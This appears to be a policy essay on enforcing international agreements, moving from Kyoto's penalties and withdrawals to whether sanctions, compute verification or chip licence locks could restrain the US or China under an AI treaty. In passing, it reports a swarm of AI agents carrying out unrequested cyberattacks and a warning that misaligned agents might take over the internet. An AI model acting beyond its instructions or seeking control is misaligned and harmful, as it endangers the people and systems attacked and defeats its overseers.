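Suppose a country had an allowance of 100 and emitted 120. It would lose 26 from its next allowance: the excess of 20, plus an extra 6. If that allowance was going to be 95, it would fall to 69. The extra 6 works like interest of about 5.4 percent a year on a five-year loan of 20.

Under Kyoto, as in the WTO, a country found in breach could not easily block the ruling. It could appeal only if it believed it had been denied due process. The ruling stood during the appeal, and overturning it required a three-quarters majority of the parties voting.

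The penalty was much weaker than the procedure, because it was deducted from an allowance that had not been set yet. Under Article 21(7) of the protocol (UNFCCC, 1997), nobody could set or change a country's target without its written consent. A country that expected to lose 26 could insist on an allowance of 121 instead of 95, and would still have 95 after the deduction. It could also refuse a new target. The targets for the second period, 2013 to 2020, took legal effect only on the period's last day.

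Suspension had a similar weakness. The branch could take away a country's right to sell, but a country that had emitted more than its allowance was unlikely to use that right because it had nothing left to sell.

It was also doubtful that the penalties were legally binding. Article 18 of the protocol allowed binding consequences only through an amendment, and an amendment binds only the countries that accept it. In 2005 the parties adopted the penalties by an ordinary decision. They promised to consider an amendment, which Saudi Arabia had proposed, but never adopted one. Article 27 also let any party leave on a year's notice once it had been a member for three years.

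Some of these weaknesses came from bargaining over who would join. Kyoto could take effect only after countries responsible for 55 percent of the richer countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. The United States, with about 36 percent of those emissions, rejected the treaty in March 2001. Russia could then block it by staying out, and so could Japan together with Canada or Australia. Japan and others used this leverage later that year to keep the penalties from becoming legally binding.

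Climate Action Network (2021), a coalition of environmental groups, recounts that the Umbrella Group, a loose alliance that included all four countries, also fought hard for rules on restoring suspended countries' trading rights. The coalition took this as a sign that those governments expected the penalties to bind them. The prospect of penalties did not keep the four countries out of Kyoto, but it gave them a reason to demand weaker terms.

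### Why Canada left

Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on 12 December 2011, hours after a UN climate conference in Durban ended. It was the first country to leave, and DW's *Quitting Kyoto* (2011) called the withdrawal a symbolic blow. Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, said leaving would save $14 billion. China Daily (2011) described this sum as penalties that Canada would have been legally bound to pay if it had not given notice by the end of the year.

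Kyoto had no fines. *Canada Formally Abandons Kyoto Protocol on Climate Change* (Curry and McCarthy, 2011) reported that the $14 billion was what Kent said Canada would have to spend on carbon credits abroad to comply with the treaty. Kent's figure was probably too high. Canada was exceeding its allowance by about a quarter, or roughly 700 million tons over the five years, so his figure implies about $20 a ton. By the end of 2012 UN credits cost less than a euro each, though buying that many would have raised the price.

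If Canada had stayed in the Kyoto Protocol and bought no allowances, the enforcement branch would have deducted about 900 million tons from its next allowance. But Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) reports that Canada, Japan and Russia had said in 2010 that they would not accept new commitments. Canada would therefore have had no next allowance to deduct from. It would have faced a public finding of breach, a demand for a plan, and the loss of its right to sell allowances, though it had none to sell.

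Kent's explanation was mostly about other countries and the target. In the statement Maclean's printed in *Canada out of Kyoto*, he said that the treaty could not work without the United States and China, and that it now covered less than 13 percent of global emissions. He said meeting the 2012 target would be equivalent to taking every vehicle off Canada's roads. This comparison ignored the option of buying credits, although he gave the cost of doing so a few lines later. He also blamed an earlier government for signing with no intention of complying.

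Kent also said that the withdrawal "formalizes what we've said since 2006", when his party took office and decided not to implement Kyoto, two years before the target period began. Advice worked no better than the threat of penalties. The compliance committee's advisory branch corresponded with Canada around the time Canada was leaving, then closed the matter.

Kyoto's penalties were weak, but leaving still spared Canada a formal finding of breach. It also helped the government at home, where a 2007 law required it to publish plans for meeting the Kyoto target and environmental groups had gone to court over the law. Parliament repealed that law in 2012. The binding target seems to have mattered much more than the penalties, and Canada would probably have left even if the same target had carried no penalties.

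Canada's exit also makes Kyoto's compliance record look better. All 36 countries that had targets for 2008 to 2012 and stayed in the protocol finished within their allowances, though nine of them did so only by buying allowances or credits. Canada, the country most likely to miss its target, had left, so the enforcement branch never had to apply its 1.3 multiplier.

### Countries that lost their trading rights

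The branch did use a different penalty, suspending several countries from carbon trading because they did not keep the reliable emissions records required to take part. The table draws on the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol* and its entries on Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania. The dates for Bulgaria come from Mondaq's *Three Central And Eastern European Countries Suspended From Kyoto Protocol Carbon Trading* (2011) and IISD (2011).

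| Country | Suspended | Reinstated | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 7 months |
| Bulgaria | June 2010 | February 2011 | 7 months |
| Romania | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 10½ months |
| Ukraine | 12 October 2011 | 9 March 2012 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | 21 December 2011 | 24 October 2012 | 10 months |

All five countries revised their reporting and got their rights back, and none left the treaty. Ukraine was the quickest and had the most to lose. It had sold more than 100 million tons of allowances since 2009, more than any other developed country, according to The Moscow Times' *More Ukraine Carbon Trade* (2012).

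The countries in the table may have lacked capacity, as a managerial writer could argue, and the plans and expert reviews may have solved their problems, which included too few trained staff and poor data on forests and land use. That explanation does not fit Croatia, which had added 3.5 million tons to its base-year emissions. This would have raised its five-year allowance by about 17 million tons. Croatia knew how to do the calculation but disagreed with the reviewers about the rule. According to the Climate Litigation Database, it dropped its objection and asked for reinstatement after about two years without trading rights.

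Sometimes the threat of a penalty was enough to make a state comply. In 2008 the branch opened a case against Canada over its national registry, the electronic system for tracking allowances, and closed the case after Canada got the registry working. Ukraine's registry was offline for a year from August 2015, and Ukraine reconnected it between the branch's preliminary finding and its final decision (UNFCCC 2016). The Canadian case is especially useful because the same government, under the same treaty, fixed its registry, which was cheap to do, but refused to meet its target.

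These penalties worked under favorable conditions. The countries could correct the breach within months, and the suspension took away something they were using or hoped to use. Most of them also belonged to the European Union or, like Croatia, were trying to join it, so leaving Kyoto would have damaged their more valuable relationship with the EU. The enforcement branch itself repeatedly lacked a quorum in 2011 and 2012 and had to collect absent members' votes electronically, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012).

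### American withdrawals from a treaty without penalties

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, even though the agreement has no penalties, which suggests that penalties are not the main reason states leave. The first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and the country rejoined on 19 February 2021, after a change of president (21st Century Chronicle). President Trump gave notice again on 27 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2025).

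The United States is also leaving the 1992 climate convention, the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris. The convention sets no binding emissions targets and has no penalties. Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2026, after a review of treaties "contrary to the interests of the United States", according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. The UN received the notice on 27 February 2026, so the country remains a party until 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). No other country has said it wants to leave, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

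A future president will find it harder to return to the Paris Agreement this time. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) explains that only parties to the convention can join the agreement, so the United States would have to rejoin the convention first if its withdrawal from it takes effect. American lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote.

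Fear of punishment can't explain these exits, because Trump could have stayed in the Paris Agreement, submitted a much weaker plan and faced nothing worse than criticism. In 2017 some White House lawyers reportedly worried that opponents might cite the agreement in American courts, but Trump's public complaints were about jobs, costs and the easier terms he thought China and India had received. In 2026 the administration sent no delegation to the climate summit in Antalya. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman 2026) quotes Trump calling global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world", and a government that believes this has little reason to stay in any climate treaty, however it is designed.

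The American refusal to join Kyoto looks similar. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) attributes the backlash to China's exemption from emissions cuts, which American politicians thought would put the American economy at a disadvantage. The Senate voted 95 to 0 against a treaty of that kind in July 1997, five months before governments adopted Kyoto. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol four months before negotiators agreed on its penalties. Both decisions came too early to be reactions to the 1.3 multiplier, although everyone knew that Kyoto would have some enforcement system.

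Defenders of the Paris design have a better argument in how the United States joined. President Obama treated the agreement as one he could accept without the Senate, where he had no hope of winning the necessary two-thirds majority. He could do this largely because the agreement's emissions targets were not legally binding. A stricter agreement would very likely have kept the United States out from the start. But joining this way also made American membership easy to reverse, because a later president could withdraw without the Senate.

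The Philippines is a clearer case of a government leaving to escape a penalty. In February 2018 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court opened a preliminary examination of killings in the government's war on drugs. President Rodrigo Duterte announced the country's withdrawal the following month, and it took effect in March 2019. The withdrawal did not protect him, because the court keeps its authority over crimes committed while a country was a member. Philippine police arrested Duterte in March 2025, after he had left office, and sent him to The Hague.

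### How large a penalty can be

A penalty has to be large enough to deter cheating and small enough that honest members still want to belong. Both limits can be calculated from a simple 2026 model, though it describes AI developers rather than states, and its author reports having no formal training in game theory. The values below are illustrative, in units such as billions of euros, so only the relationships between them matter.

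| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Value of membership | V | 0.48 |
| Cost of following the rules | C | 0.20 |
| Extra gain from secretly breaking them | G | 0.35 |
| Cost of hiding the violation | H | 0.10 |
| Chance that a cheater receives a penalty | p | 0.50 |
| Chance that an honest member receives one by mistake | q | 0.06 |

If the penalty is F, an honest member gets V − C − qF, a cheater gets V + G − H − pF, and an outsider gets nothing. An honest member does better than a cheater if F is greater than (G + C − H)/(p − q), which is 0.45/0.44, or 1.02. An honest member does better than an outsider if F is less than (V − C)/q, which is 0.28/0.06, or 4.67. Any penalty between 1.02 and 4.67 therefore makes honest membership better than both cheating and staying out.

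The upper limit exists only because the agreement sometimes punishes innocent members by mistake. If it never did, an honest developer would have no reason to fear even an enormous penalty. If the chance of a mistake rose from 6 percent to about 19 percent, the two limits would meet and no penalty would work. Clear rules and good inspections therefore make penalties more acceptable as well as more effective. The model omits governments' doubts about whether their successors will comply. Those doubts make joining risky even if only violators are punished.

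The model also leaves out withdrawal, the option Canada used. The calculation below adds it and is not a result of the published model. Suppose membership is worth V − C = 0.28 every period, and a member gives each period d times the weight of the one before. A member that has just received a penalty can pay and stay, or leave and pay nothing. Staying is worth 0.28d in the next period, 0.28d² in the one after, and so on, for a total of d(V − C)/(1 − d). The member will leave rather than pay a penalty larger than this total.

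When d is 0.9, the largest penalty that can be collected from a member that is free to leave is 2.52, which is more than the 1.02 needed to deter cheating. When d is 0.7, the largest is 0.65, which is too small. Penalties can deter cheating only if d is above about 0.79. Allowing for penalties that an honest member might later receive by mistake lowers the two maximums to 1.64 and 0.57, so cheating can still be deterred when d is 0.9 but not when it is 0.7.

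Even a prudent government may have a low d if it expects to lose the next election or doubts that the agreement will last. Departures also make further departures more likely. In the model, V is proportional to the share of advanced AI capacity that the agreement covers, which starts at 60 percent. If a large member left and the share fell to 40 percent, the ceiling at d = 0.9 would drop from 2.52 to 1.08, barely enough to deter cheating.

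In 2011 the Canadian government said that Kyoto cost more than it was worth, so by its account V − C was negative. A member in that position will leave rather than accept any penalty, and removing the penalties would not make membership worth having. The Trump administration seems to have viewed the Paris Agreement similarly, although membership cost it very little. Governments accept the risk of penalties when membership is valuable. China, for example, negotiated for fifteen years to join the WTO despite the risk of retaliation.

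Drafters can raise the largest penalty a state will accept by making withdrawal less attractive. They can keep a state liable after it leaves for what it did as a member, as the International Criminal Court does with individuals, or hold a deposit that a violator forfeits. They can also penalize non-members, as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban does. If outsiders lost 0.16 per period, even a member with d at 0.7 would be better off accepting a penalty of 1.02 than leaving.

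### Treaties that states never joined

Researchers can count withdrawals because a state that leaves a treaty has to send a notice, but states that stay out because of a penalty clause send no such notice. Negotiators also tend to drop a penalty clause when they expect an important government to refuse it, and the treaty is then recorded as one that never had penalties. The effect that the Paris designers feared could therefore be large even if no state withdrew.

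The American exits show that a great power may leave a treaty that has no penalties, and the suspensions under Kyoto show that states can accept a penalty and stay. But we can't tell from these cases how many of the Paris Agreement's 195 original parties would have refused to join a version with penalties. The bargaining of 2001 suggests that some would at least have demanded weaker rules in return for accepting penalties.

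Optional protocols offer a better way to estimate the effect, because they let states accept the same rules with or without a means of enforcing them. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights has about 174 parties. A separate protocol lets individuals complain to a committee of experts, whose findings carry no penalty. About a third of the treaty's parties, including the United States, have not accepted the protocol. That share probably overstates how many states would stay out of the treaty if the complaints procedure were compulsory, since some would accept it in order to join. But a procedure with real penalties would presumably put off more states than this one does.

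## Could sanctions restrain a leading AI power in time?

If the United States and China both joined an agreement limiting AI and one of them later broke it, the violator could veto any Security Council sanctions. A penalty would therefore have to come from the other power and whatever governments were willing to follow it. They would have to complete all five steps, from detecting the breach to changing the violator's policy, before the violator got what it wanted.

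### Detecting a secret training run

Most proposed agreements rely on a compute threshold, so inspectors would mainly look for chips. The table shows how many of Nvidia's H100 chips a developer would need to finish a training run in 100 days if the chips ran at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. Newer chips are several times faster, so the developer would need fewer of them.

| Size of the training run (operations) | H100 chips needed | Approximate power use |
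|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

Using satellites and spies, a rival would have a fair chance of noticing 29,000 chips. A site with only 290 would be harder to detect because it would use roughly as much electricity as a large supermarket.

Recent evidence suggests that violators would need fewer chips than many treaty designers assumed. In December 2026 the chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used under 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do, and that public estimates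 of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders' estimates would probably be even less accurate for a secret model than for these commercially available ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in about two years and seven months. An agreement that restricted research would presumably slow this progress, though nobody knows by how much.

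A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models every year. It would also catch more harmless ones. The research group Epoch AI points out that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company has instead recommended a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He argued that relying on 10<sup>26</sup> alone had left one serious incident outside regulation, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

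On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities need. If those abilities first appear well above 10<sup>26</sup>, inspectors still have some margin, but if they appear at 10<sup>25</sup>, the threshold would have to be so low that inspectors would need to monitor thousands of ordinary projects.

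Besides the final training run, developers also use a great deal of computing power on experiments to learn how to train the model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. By that formula, a secret project with the usual labor but a tenth of the usual research compute would advance at about 35 percent of the usual speed. This favors agreements that limit a country's total research compute, which is harder to hide than one training run.

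In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) argues that verification is close to hopeless. Nuclear programs need enrichment plants and rare materials that inspectors can look for, but an AI data center looks much like one used to forecast the weather. To build a capable model, he writes, "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice." That is true of modest models, but developers of the largest ones need tens of thousands of chips that only a few companies can make.

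Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend using that weak point in the supply chain to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because a violator could spread one training run across many small sites. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but most of the other methods in the paper need years of research. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic and finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, even under pessimistic assumptions.

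All these methods need the cooperation of the state under inspection. A United Nations brief (2025) concludes that self-reporting by developers doesn't replace external oversight. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal to add independent evaluators inside the laboratories, who would test what finished models can do and measure how much of the research AI is doing. A government that wanted to cheat could expel the evaluators or move the work to a military site. Expelling them would at least be a visible warning, as it was when North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors.

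Governments could test how well detection works before signing a treaty. One team would hide a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations among ordinary data centers, and a second would try to find it using only the access the treaty would allow. If the second team usually failed or took most of a year, Koonin's view would look right, at least for thresholds that low.

Attributing a breach to a government may be easier than detecting it, since few states have enough chips. But attribution is harder when companies use chips they don't own. Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best processors could still rent them in data centers abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. If inspectors found a forbidden training run in Malaysia, the Chinese government could blame the company, the company could blame a subsidiary, and Malaysia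 could say it had only supplied the building.

### How soon sanctions must begin

Suppose a state gains 1 unit a month for 24 months from a breach, and sanctions take away 2 units a month from the day they begin until the end of that period. The state gains 24 units in total from the breach. Sanctions that begin after t months take away 2 × (24 − t) units, which is more than 24 only if t is less than 12. A government that expected sanctions to begin in the second year would therefore go ahead with the breach, even though they would reduce its gain.

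The deadline depends on how severe the sanctions are and how likely the violator thinks they are.

| Cost of sanctions per month | Must begin within, if certain | Must begin within, if the violator sees a 75 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 months | No start is early enough |
| 2 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 4 | 18 months | 16 months |

The time available to impose sanctions starts running when the breach occurs, even if nobody has discovered it yet. If governments had 12 months, and inspectors took five to find the breach and two more to rule out an innocent explanation, five would remain to agree on sanctions costing 2 a month. The UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran took about 45 and 52 months to begin, even though neither country could veto them.

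AI development moves much faster than sanctions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that the United States leads China by around seven months. If the United States stopped at an agreed limit and China secretly continued at its usual pace, China would catch up in about that time. Finke also reports that the fastest-built leading AI data center so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned schedule for a much larger, one-gigawatt center is twelve months. These building times matter less for the two leading powers, since each already has large data centers and could start a forbidden project immediately.

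Individual governments can act much sooner than the Security Council. Western governments froze Russia's reserves within days of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and China announced controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. In both cases nobody doubted what the other side had done, and officials had prepared their response in advance. But a disputed reading from a data center would give governments that trade heavily with the suspected violator a reason to wait for better evidence.

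The example also assumes that the benefits of a breach arrive evenly and then stop. Suppose instead that, after ten months, the violator develops something that gives it a permanent advantage worth another 30 units. The breach is now worth 54 units over the 24 months, while even sanctions lasting the whole period would cost the violator only 48. If sanctions began after a year and the violator gave in at once, it would have gained 42 units and lost almost nothing. Researchers might record this as a successful sanction, although the violator had gained from the breach.

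The other states could try to remove this profit by continuing the sanctions after the violator stopped. But countermeasures have to end once a state complies, although it may still owe compensation. A coalition would also struggle to keep paying for sanctions against a government that had already given in. Iran could ship its enriched uranium abroad, but a state that deleted a forbidden model could keep a hidden copy, and its researchers would still know how they had trained it.

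It is disputed whether a breach would bring a lasting advantage. AI leads have so far been short, because rivals copy methods and hire each other's staff. A lead might last longer if AI systems did most of the research needed to improve them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", meaning progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. If the acceleration compounds, she adds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In that case, even a penalty that arrived in ten months might be too late. The gap between the leading developers and their followers during 2027 should provide some evidence. If it widens as AI takes over more of the research, late punishment will deter very little. If it stays near seven months, a violator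 would probably have to worry about penalties in the second year as well as the first.

### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known estimate of how often sanctions work comes from a book by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. A case counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. In the 2007 edition, written with Barbara Oegg, 70 of 204 cases (34 percent) succeeded. The success rate was 51 percent when the goal was a modest change of policy, 31 percent when it was to weaken the target's military, and 21 percent when it was to stop a military adventure.

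The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition in a 1997 article, *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*. The edition listed 40 successes in 115 cases, but Pape accepted only five, a success rate of about 4 percent. He argued that force or the threat of it had decided the outcome in 18 of the others and that the target had never conceded in eight. He classed six more as ordinary trade disputes and three as unclear. Elliott replied that governments normally combine sanctions with other pressure, so it makes little sense to count only the cases in which sanctions worked alone.

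Newer data have not settled how often sanctions work. Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues introduced the Global Sanctions Database in 2020 with 729 cases from 1950 to 2016. They found that success rates rose until about 1995 and then fell. But they judged success largely from official statements, and governments that impose sanctions have an interest in declaring them successful. All of these counts also tend to miss threats that succeeded before anyone imposed a sanction. Daniel Drezner found in 2003 that American threats of sanctions over trade and regulation were more likely to win concessions when the sanctions never took effect.

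Two teams could settle part of this dispute by classifying the same cases, including threats of sanctions, under rules agreed beforehand. The result would still be weak evidence about sanctions on the United States or China. In most of the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the sanctioning side's economy was more than ten times as large as the target's, while the American economy is less than twice the size of China's. The closest parallels are discouraging. In January 1980 the United States stopped the sale of 17 million tons of grain to the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet government bought grain from Argentina and other suppliers, President Reagan lifted the embargo after fifteen months, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

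### What chip and rare-earth controls have shown

The United States and China have restricted each other's access to technology and materials for several years. These restrictions are the best available evidence of how much harm each country can inflict and withstand, although neither imposed them to punish a treaty violation.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Four years later, Chinese models were only about seven months behind. Chinese developers complain of having too few chips, so the gap might have been smaller without the controls, but the controls did not stop them. One reason is that the United States left loopholes. It did not act against the rental of chips abroad until November 2026, with a rule that puts more scrutiny on sales to third-party data centers (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI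 chips abroad*, 2026). Companies will need licenses to ship to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that American lawmakers are also examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips.

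China's rare-earth controls had faster effects. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, and since April 2025 its exporters have needed a license for each sale of any of seven elements, including two used in the strongest magnets. The licenses disrupted supply chains for cars, electronics and weapons, according to The Wire China. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week that May because it had run out of magnets. In October 2025 China added five more elements and extended its rules to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths.

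After talks with the United States, China suspended the October rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule extending its own export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. A separate suspension for other critical minerals runs until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). If China lets the suspensions lapse, the controls will return by default, much like the UN sanctions on Iran. Before the extension, Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that their return could halt production of goods ranging from smartphones to F-35 fighters.

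This history suggests that sanctions can sometimes move a great power. The United States cut its tariffs on China from 145 percent to 30 percent in May 2025, about five weeks after the first rare-earth controls, although falling stock markets and worried retailers also played a part. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of more powerful chips to China, and The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the shift to fear of trade disruption. But a government can quickly reverse a tariff or an export rule and impose it again the next year. Abandoning a project that its generals considered essential to national survival would be much harder.

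China has also shown that it will accept losses to reduce its dependence on American chips, so it has less to fear from losing access to them. By May 2026 Chinese companies, following guidance from Beijing, had not completed purchases of the chips that the United States had approved, according to Alternet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, which cites Reuters. American conditions on the sales were another obstacle.

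The United States would also find it hard to use chips as a sanction against China, because it already withholds its best ones. A penalty deters only if the target can avoid it by complying, so a cutoff gives China no reason to comply if it expects to be cut off either way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and eventual coordination with authoritarian governments, but also asked the American government not to sell China powerful chips or the machines for making them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the Chinese government's response was hostile.

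Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle trade to win a deal that binds both countries. This would give China something to gain by agreeing. It would work only if American officials were willing to relax the pressure afterward, but many of them want the chip controls for reasons unrelated to any treaty.

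If the United States were the violator, the penalty would have to come from China or from American allies. American companies rely on Taiwan to make most of their advanced chips and on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the smallest circuits. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle do more damage to American AI than any Security Council resolution. But both rely on the United States for their defense, and it is hard to imagine Taiwan's government withholding chips from the United States to enforce a treaty on China's behalf.

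Cutting off new chips would also take effect slowly, because the old ones would keep working. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A determined government could therefore requisition chips that its companies now use for advertising or customer service and keep a forbidden project going for years.

Rare earths have a different weakness as leverage, because each time China restricts exports, it gives buyers another reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. The threat therefore probably loses some force with use. War on the Rocks argues that other countries could expand production of light rare earths quickly once investment and permits were in place. Heavy ones, including the dysprosium in high-performance magnets, would take longer. The Asia Society calls the result of these controls and countermeasures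 a "two-way leverage contest".

If the rare-earth controls return at the next deadline, in January 2027, they could provide better evidence of how long both countries can hold out. The useful things to learn will be how many weeks American factories can run on their stocks and whether the American government changes an important security policy or only a tariff. A quick retreat on security would suggest that sanctions can restrain a great power fast enough to keep up with AI development.

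### Reasons to comply without sanctions

Koonin argues that states "comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not". Advanced AI brings military and economic power, so he expects states to be more tempted to cheat as the technology improves. He also thinks voters would turn against restraint, since the same models help doctors, farmers and software developers. Unlike a ban on nuclear weapons, limits on AI could mean giving up benefits such as better cancer tests.

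Koonin would limit treaties to narrow uses of AI that have few benefits, such as designing biological weapons or attacking the computers that control nuclear arsenals. States would have less reason to cheat on such a ban. But the danger may come from the same general model that does useful research, so a narrow ban might not cover the most important risks. His comparison with climate treaties is also incomplete, because a country that loses control of an AI system may well be the first country harmed, while one that breaks a climate promise bears only a small part of the resulting harm.

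To plan for a pessimistic case, Finke assumes that reputation would be a great power's main reason to comply if other states couldn't physically stop its AI development. On that assumption, material penalties would be minor, and a violator would mostly lose the trust of its trading partners. Finke adds that this trust is worth more if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with those without it, which is uncertain. Losing that trust might not deter a state that expected to win. Once a state had a commanding lead in AI, other governments might need its technology too much to shun it.

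A government that feared the technology itself would have a more direct reason to comply. In the earlier example, a breach brought in 24 units. If the government believed that its own project had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 500 units, the expected loss would be 25, and it would comply even without sanctions. At 4 percent, the expected loss would be 20, and it would cheat. The government would also need to be confident that its rival was complying, because holding back avoids little of the risk if the rival builds the dangerous system anyway. Fear of a shared catastrophe therefore makes verification more important.

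Such fear had some political effect in 2026. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet. Concern about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Koonin notes that the historian Niall Ferguson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to his in another Hoover paper. Ferguson thinks the race is dangerous enough to justify a rapid détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control.

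Nuclear history only partly supports this hope. Finke points out that governments accepted intrusive inspections because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, which exempts the five powers that hold the Security Council veto. The United States and the Soviet Union later let each other's inspectors into missile bases, after two decades of negotiation. By then each had thousands of warheads, so a little cheating would not have changed the balance between them, but a little cheating on AI might.

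Speeches about catastrophe are weak evidence of what a government believes. It would be much stronger evidence if the United States or China let foreign inspectors into a military data center, or stopped a promising project of its own before its rival did.

### Controlling the chips directly

The renewable chip licenses that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft could avoid many of the problems of sanctions. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would check the license, which might last 30 days and need digital signatures from both the American and Chinese governments. If either government stopped signing, the other's chips would shut down within a month.

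Unlike a sanction, which adds to the violator's costs, this ends its gains. In the earlier example, if inspectors took five months to find the breach and the licenses ran out a month later, the violator would gain 6 units instead of 24. Countries wouldn't have to form a coalition or give up trade. The expired licenses would also stop every monitored chip the violator had already installed, which an export ban can't do.

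Scher and Thiergart describe a version of this processor that could also check what a chip is doing without revealing the owner's secrets. It would sit in an enclosure designed to destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one form of it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also discuss a simpler device that limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. A treaty could use such limits without giving anyone the power to switch chips off. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run.

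No such system was in operation when Finke wrote in July 2026. The main technical worry is that a government would have its rival's locks in its own buildings, where the country's best engineers could study them for years. The locks also wouldn't cover the many chips both countries already own without them, or the growing number China makes itself. Researchers could test the locks by giving prototypes to several well-funded teams, including some from intelligence agencies, and paying those that broke in. If no team succeeded in a year, governments would have a reason to take the idea seriously.

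The political obstacle may be larger. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether one of its chips contained a "back door" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did. Under a treaty, China would have to accept such a device openly, and the American armed forces would have to run their AI on chips that the Chinese government could switch off. Separate rules for military chips would make the plan easier to accept but leave out the projects that matter most. Two governments that trusted each other enough to install these switches might not need them, though the same could be said of many inspections that states have accepted.

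### Smaller states

Sanctions have a much better chance against countries other than the leading AI powers. Most countries have no Security Council veto, import all their advanced chips and would need years to replace those imports. Koonin, despite his doubts, accepts that nuclear nonproliferation worked where the United States and its allies were willing to keep up pressure on specific states. In 1975 South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for weapons. The United States threatened to withhold financing for a nuclear reactor and hinted that it might reconsider the alliance. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976, before construction began.

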